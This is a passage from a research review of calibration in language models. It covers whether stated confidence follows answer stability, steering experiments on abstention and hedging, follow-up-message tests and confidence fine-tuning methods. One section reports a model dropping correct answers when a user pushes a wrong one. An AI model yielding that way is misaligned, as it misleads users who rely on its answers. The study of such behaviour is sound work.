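3. Draw two further batches of about 30 samples at the same temperature, and use them to measure the stability of each answer.
4. Ask for confidence in a separate call, with every answer in the same role. Use at least two formats, because *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that ratings change with the format, and set aside any format with nearly constant scores.
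5. Run at least 20 models from other families on the same questions to measure difficulty and how much the question divides them. Have several of them rate the tested model's answers too.
6. Train the pre-answer probe on a different set of questions.
7. Fit the regression in stages: stability alone, then difficulty and problem type, then length, then the probe score. Report the two stability slopes at every stage, and add correctness only as a separate analysis.
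8. Estimate the within-question slope again with a free constant for each question. Add the interactions with problem type.
9. Correct for noise in stability, vary the assumed reliability of difficulty, and resample whole questions to get the error bars.
10. Compare the model's own ratings with its peers' ratings as predictors of its stability.

The table shows the results to expect if only one explanation were true. The between-question slope is the slope after controlling for difficulty but not for the probe score.

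| What the stated confidence depends on | Between-question slope | Within-question slope | Own ratings compared with peers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pre-answer signal of the model's own uncertainty | Positive | Zero | Better across questions, no better within them |
| A post-answer signal of how likely the model was to give this answer | Positive | Positive | Better both across and within questions |
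| The general difficulty of the question | Near zero | Zero | No better |
| How plausible the answer would look to any model | Small or zero | Positive | No better |
| A learned manner of speaking | Near zero, or different in each format | Zero, unless the answer's wording triggers a phrase | No better |

The between-question slope is the least conclusive of the three results, because an imperfect measure of difficulty can make it positive under any explanation in the table. The comparison with peers can miss a real link between the model's ratings and its internal state. If the peers have learned the same facts and are uncertain about the same questions, their ratings may predict the model's stability as well as its own ratings do, even when that link exists.

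## Experiments that change confidence or stability

A regression can't always show whether a model's confidence depends on its own uncertainty or on how hard the question is. An intervention changes one quantity while keeping the question the same, so the question's difficulty can't explain a change in confidence or stability.

### What each change can show

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Kazakhstan answers Astana half the time and Almaty the other half, and states 55% confidence after either answer. Researchers could train it on documents that name Astana as the capital until it always gives that answer, then ask for its confidence again. If it now states 95%, its confidence depends on something the training changed, possibly the split between the two answers. If it still states 55%, its confidence doesn't follow the stability of its answers, at least on this question.

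Changing the temperature wouldn't be a fair test. A lower temperature makes the answers more stable but doesn't change the probabilities the model computes. If researchers ask for its confidence in the same answer in a separate call at temperature 0, the model receives the same input whichever temperature produced the answer, so it gives the same rating whatever its confidence depends on.

The opposite experiment changes stated confidence, for instance with a steering vector, and then resamples the answers. If the model now states 95% but still splits evenly between the cities, researchers can change its stated confidence without changing its answers, but this doesn't show what its confidence normally depends on. If the answers also become more stable, the vector has altered something that affects both.

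An intervention that directly affects both stability and confidence provides little evidence that confidence follows stability. Suppose researchers add a passage that gives the answer, Astana, and both stability and confidence rise. The model may be more confident because its answers are no longer divided, or because it states high confidence whenever it has a passage to read. In the second case, the passage affects stability and confidence separately, as question difficulty can in an ordinary correlation. An equally long passage without the answer would help as a control here, as in Kossen and colleagues' test.

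### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose between answering and abstaining. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the experiment in four phases.

| Phase | What the model does | What the researchers test |
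|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks one of four options, then rates its answer in a separate call | Confidence before abstaining is possible |
| 2 | Answers the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain | Whether confidence from phase 1 predicts abstention |
| 3 | Repeats phase 2 on 500 questions while researchers steer its activations | Whether changing the internal signal changes abstention |
| 4 | Abstains if its confidence is below a stated threshold | Whether changing the rule changes abstention |

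The study tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 80 billion. It dropped Llama 3.1 70B because that model abstained on only 4% of the questions.

The main measure of confidence is the token probability of the option chosen in phase 1, rescaled with the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o that temperature was 4.1, so the rescaled probability is the stability its answer would have if researchers sampled the option numbers at that temperature. For the verbal rating, each model chose one of ten labels.

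In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Kumaran and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to see what predicted abstention. Pseudo-R² measures how much a predictor improves the fit, with 0 meaning no improvement.

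| Predictor of GPT-4o's abstention | Pseudo-R² on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaled token probability | 0.106 |
| Difficulty (GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with shuffled options) | 0.019 |
| Topic and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| How closely text found on Wikipedia matches the question | 0.005 |

With all four predictors in the same regression, the standardised effect of token probability was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. Ten more points of confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely. But the pseudo-R² was only 0.106, so even the best predictor left most of the variation unexplained. The difficulty score is based on how often GPT-4o itself succeeds, so it is closer to a measure of the model's own reliability than of general difficulty, which would need the error rates of other models.

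In phase 3, the researchers built a steering vector for Gemma. They averaged its activations over 25 correct answers for which the best option was far more probable than abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 correct answers for which it was only slightly more probable. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. At the strongest setting, adding the vector cut this rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less, from 59.2% when it abstained most to 53.7% when it abstained least.

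Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the abstain option to the real ones and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems, because Gemma always gave the most probable of the five options, so once its probability moved from "abstain" to a real answer, the decision had changed too. A vector that only raised or lowered the probability of option 5 would produce the same result. The intervention therefore alters both quantities at once.

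A later experiment comes closer to isolating confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, steering Gemma models along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often they abstained, according to Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026).

In Phase 4, the researchers changed the instruction instead of the activations, telling the model to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Threshold and token probability had similar standardised effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09), while difficulty had almost none (0.05). GPT-4o didn't apply the rule literally. At a rescaled confidence of 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that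 made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore follow such a rule, but its use of confidence depends on the prompt's wording.

#### What verbal confidence adds

Verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. But the ratings still improved predictions of abstention in all four models, in both phase 2 and phase 4, after the researchers controlled for token probability, difficulty and the other measures. Token probability also improved predictions that already included the verbal ratings.

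Verbal confidence and the rescaled probability of the answer had a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The rescaled probability of a one-token answer is also a measure of its stability, so this is another estimate of how closely verbal confidence follows stability. It is higher than the average of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found within their classification settings. The models here are much larger than theirs, and the questions are all factual.

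Kumaran and colleagues interpret the separate contribution of verbal confidence as a sign that the model evaluates its own answer. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that both measures are noisy versions of the same internal signal. Each would then add information to the other, just as a second thermometer improves an estimate of the temperature even though both measure the same thing.

Gemma's activations give weak evidence that its verbal ratings don't mainly reflect how hard the question looks. At the last token before the answer, a linear probe predicted 39% of the variance in verbal ratings and 58% of the variance in token-based confidence. At the end of the question, before Gemma had read the options, it predicted almost none of either. If the ratings mainly reflected apparent difficulty, the activations at that earlier point should have predicted them at least slightly. However,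 the activations at the last token of a question may not contain all the information the model has computed about it.

### Turning the hedging up or down

Researchers can also change how sure an answer sounds. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) found that a single direction in a model's activations controls how much uncertainty its wording expresses. Before any adjustment, this verbal uncertainty correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, the model's uncertainty about what the answer should be. The mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty was a better predictor of hallucinations than semantic uncertainty alone, which suggests that a model's wording contains some information about errors that the spread of its answers does not.

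Ji and colleagues then adjusted the direction while the model was answering, to make its wording better match its semantic uncertainty. On short answers, this cut confident hallucinations by about 30%, so a model that would have made 20 confident errors in 100 answers would make about 14.

That figure needs to be read alongside the share of confident right answers lost, because adding "possibly" to a random 30% of answers would also remove about 30% of the confident errors, along with 30% of the confident right answers. An adjustment that works should spare most of the confident right answers. It also can't remove the confidence from stable mistakes. A model that always names Sydney has low semantic uncertainty, so the adjustment should leave its wording firm.

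As with Miao and Ungar's steering, the researchers supply the target. The experiment shows that a model's wording can match its semantic uncertainty more closely when something outside the model measures that uncertainty. The moderate correlation before the intervention suggests that the model makes limited use of this information by itself.

### What a follow-up message changes

A user can also intervene on a model by replying to it. Tran asked models short questions and then sent one of four fixed messages: a request to answer again, agreement with the answer, a challenge that proposed a wrong answer, or a challenge that proposed the right one. The first turn was identical in all four conditions, so any difference had to come from the message. The table shows the changes for Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

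| Second message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Verbal confidence | Answer likelihood | Probability of judging its answer true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again | 0 | 5 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Agreement | 2 | 8 | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Challenge with the right answer | 65 | 15 | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

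Answer likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It rose after all four messages, while verbal confidence fell. When the user only asked again, few answers changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse, but verbal confidence fell by 0.10 and likelihood rose by 0.14.

The likelihood probably rose because the model's first answer is now part of the conversation, and repeating a phrase is easier than producing it for the first time, rather than because the model had become surer of the fact. Tran generated answers at temperature 0 and didn't resample the second turn, so likelihood is the closest available measure of stability here, but only a rough one.

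Verbal confidence followed the stability of the answers only weakly. After a reply that agreed with the model, 10 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong, and verbal confidence fell by 0.10. After a challenge that gave no reason ("I think that's wrong"), 83 switched, but confidence fell by only 0.16.

Answer length doesn't seem to explain the fall. When Tran removed the part of the change that length could predict, verbal confidence still fell by 0.13 on average. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns, but the message "Again, briefly" also adds a turn, and verbal confidence fell by only 0.01 after it. The longer request tells the model not to change its answer unless it is sure it was wrong, and the mention of being wrong may have lowered its verbal confidence.

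No other model showed exactly the same pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B's verbal confidence fell after all four messages on each of the six sets of questions that Tran gave it. No other model with usable ratings did this. Phi-4's verbal confidence rose after all four messages, and that of the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 rose slightly when the user agreed. Likelihood was more consistent, rising after a request to answer again in three of the four other models that Tran checked, but not in Mistral 7B. The analysis was also exploratory. Before collecting any data, Tran predicted that misleading persuasion would raise verbal confidence, but it had the opposite effect.

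Tran also tested whether a model abstains on questions it repeatedly gets wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 81 wrong answers when asked again, and a fresh chat corrected none of them. When allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. Used as a warning of error, abstention has an AUROC of 0.66, so the model could distinguish some persistent errors from persistent correct answers.

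### Training as a test

If a model can learn to state the stability of its answers, the information must be available to it in some form. Three studies trained models on confidence targets derived from ten sampled answers per question, but the targets differed.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* uses a method called faithful uncertainty tuning, which adds a hedge to each sampled answer. The hedge matches the share of the other samples that don't contradict that answer. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

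CogAlign, from Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, gives each question one target based mainly on A, the share of samples that are correct. H is the entropy of the other answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and u is the share of samples in which the model declines to answer:

target = 0.25 × (1 − u) × (1 − H), if no sample is correct

target = A + 0.25 × (1 − A) × H, otherwise

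*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) converts the number of correct samples directly into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The table compares the three targets.

| Ten samples | Faithful uncertainty tuning | CogAlign | Cacioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical right answers | "certain" | 1.00 | 95% |
| Ten identical wrong answers | "certain" | 0.25 | 5% |
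| Ten different wrong answers | "impossible" | 0 | 5% |
| Two right answers, eight identical wrong ones | "almost impossible" for the right answer, "quite likely" for the wrong one | 0.20 | 25% |

Only faithful uncertainty tuning teaches a model to match its confidence to the stability of its answers. CogAlign and Cacioli's method mostly teach the model to predict whether it will be right, so they set a low confidence target when it consistently gives the same wrong answer. Because they set one target per question, they also can't teach the model to be more confident in an answer it gives often than in one it gives rarely to the same question.

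#### Hedges that match the samples

The tuning data came from 5,654 PopQA questions. The researchers trained Tülu 3 8B and two OLMo 2 models, and tried both placing the hedge within the sentence and adding it at the end. The scores are cMFG, measured on separate PopQA questions.

| Model | Before, plain prompt | Before, asked to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
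| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A model that sounded 50% sure of everything would score 0.75, so a score near that level doesn't by itself show that hedges follow stability. With woven-in hedges, OLMo 2 13B varied its wording, calling 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible" and under 2% "certain". If the same mixture of hedges had been assigned to answers at random, and confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its cMFG would have been about 0.63. Its actual score of 0.78 is good evidence that the trained hedges follow stability.

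The gains carried over to other trivia. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA without training on either.

The tuning also comes close to changing confidence alone, because it changed the wording a great deal while leaving the answers mostly the same. With woven-in hedges, the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The spread of its answers over different meanings changed little more after training than it varied between two batches of samples from the original model.

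Some printed samples suggest that the trained model's hedges vary between answers to the same question. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, it usually wrote that it was "very likely" or "quite likely" to be Woody Allen, but one sample put "almost impossible" before an odd name. The hedge comes first in these sentences, so the model can't have based it on an answer it had already written. After writing "almost impossible", it must continue with a name that it would rarely give. To do this well, it needs some information about the range of its answers before it names one. Two example questions aren't enough to show that it does this reliably. The method also produces some strange prose, because the model may call its best guess "unlikely".

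#### Targets that include correctness

CogAlign uses reinforcement learning with a reward that increases as the stated confidence gets closer to the target, plus a bonus for a correct answer. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, then tested them on those two datasets and four others.

| Test questions | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
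|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.61 → 0.73 |
| ScienceQA | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| SportQA | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.31 → 0.05 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| StrategyQA | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.23 → 0.07 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.56 → 0.66 |

Calibration improved more evenly than discrimination, which stayed modest on some of the new sets. Training on only the share of correct samples or only semantic entropy also helped, but combining them gave better ECE and AUROC on the two training sets for both models.

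These scores all compare confidence with correctness. To test whether Llama recognised the limits of its knowledge, Li and colleagues compared questions it always got right with questions on which it gave many different wrong answers. The gap in average confidence between the two groups, on a scale of 10, grew from 0.6 points before training (9.9 and 9.3) to 3.7 points after (9.1 and 5.4). But the groups differ in both correctness and stability. A third group of questions, on which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, would have separated the two factors. High confidence on those questions would mean that the model's confidence follows stability, and low confidence would mean that the model has learned to predict its errors.

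#### A failed plan and a rescue

Cacioli pre-registered a small trial with Gemma 3 4B. The training data came from 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the plan was to keep only those for which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. The trial failed on 1,000 new questions, where the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the pre-registered criterion for stopping.

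The filter left few examples of uncertainty in the training data. Gemma got all ten samples right on 963 questions and all ten wrong on 729, with mixed results on only 308. Because the filter kept only questions with a correct majority, most targets were 95%, and a model can fit such data by stating 95% every time.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control copy, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled, reached only 0.501, so learning to state varied confidence numbers wasn't enough. The 0.774 result came after the planned test had failed and comes from one model and one training run, so it needs replication.

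The trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%. It had learned to sort questions into two groups, which its mostly all-or-nothing targets rewarded, but showed no ability to grade the cases in between. A probe of the original Gemma's activations just after the answer had already reached an AUROC of 0.837, so the trained model's stated confidence reflected only part of the available information. Accuracy also fell to 49.7%, so the intervention changed the answers as well as the confidence.

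The training's effect on confidence transferred only weakly to MMLU, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy appeared to rise from 54.2% to 77.4%, although the model was trained only on trivia. A change in format is a more likely cause than new knowledge, because the trained model wrote short answers in a different style and needed a separate parsing program. The shuffled control is of little use here because the program could parse only 66 of the control's 498 replies.

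### Its own stability, or which questions are hard?

All three methods could work without self-knowledge, since a model can learn to hedge whenever a name or title looks unfamiliar. Transfer from PopQA to TriviaQA doesn't rule this out, because unfamiliar names signal difficulty in both. Shuffling the targets doesn't rule it out either, because it removes information about both the model's own answers and the question's difficulty. A model that learned only difficulty would therefore still beat the control.

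A stronger control would swap targets between models. Researchers would train one copy of model A on A's own stability and another copy on model B's stability for the same questions, then test both on new questions where A and B differ. If both copies predict A's stability equally well, the first copy learned nothing from A's own targets beyond general difficulty. If the first copy predicts it better, that would suggest it learned something specific to A, but this could just be which topics A is weak on, which an outside observer could also learn from A's records. The peer-model comparison described earlier can help test for this.

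The cleanest test would combine training with the first kind of intervention. After a model has learned to report its stability, researchers would teach it new facts without any further practice at stating confidence. They could use invented people, so that the model starts with no knowledge of them, and sort them into three groups:

| What the new documents contain | Familiarity of the name | Stability of the answer | Confidence if the model reads its own stability | Confidence if it judges by familiarity |
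|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same birthplace every time | High | High | High | High |
| One birthplace in half the documents, another in the rest | High | About 50% | About 50% | High |
| The name, but no birthplace | High | Low | Low | High |

The questions would have the same form in every group, and the researchers could assign names to groups at random, so neither wording nor general difficulty could explain a difference between groups. They would still need to resample the answers to confirm that the documents had produced the intended stability. They should also check whether the model's confidence on unrelated questions had shifted, which would mean that the new training had changed how the model reports confidence as well as the facts it learned.
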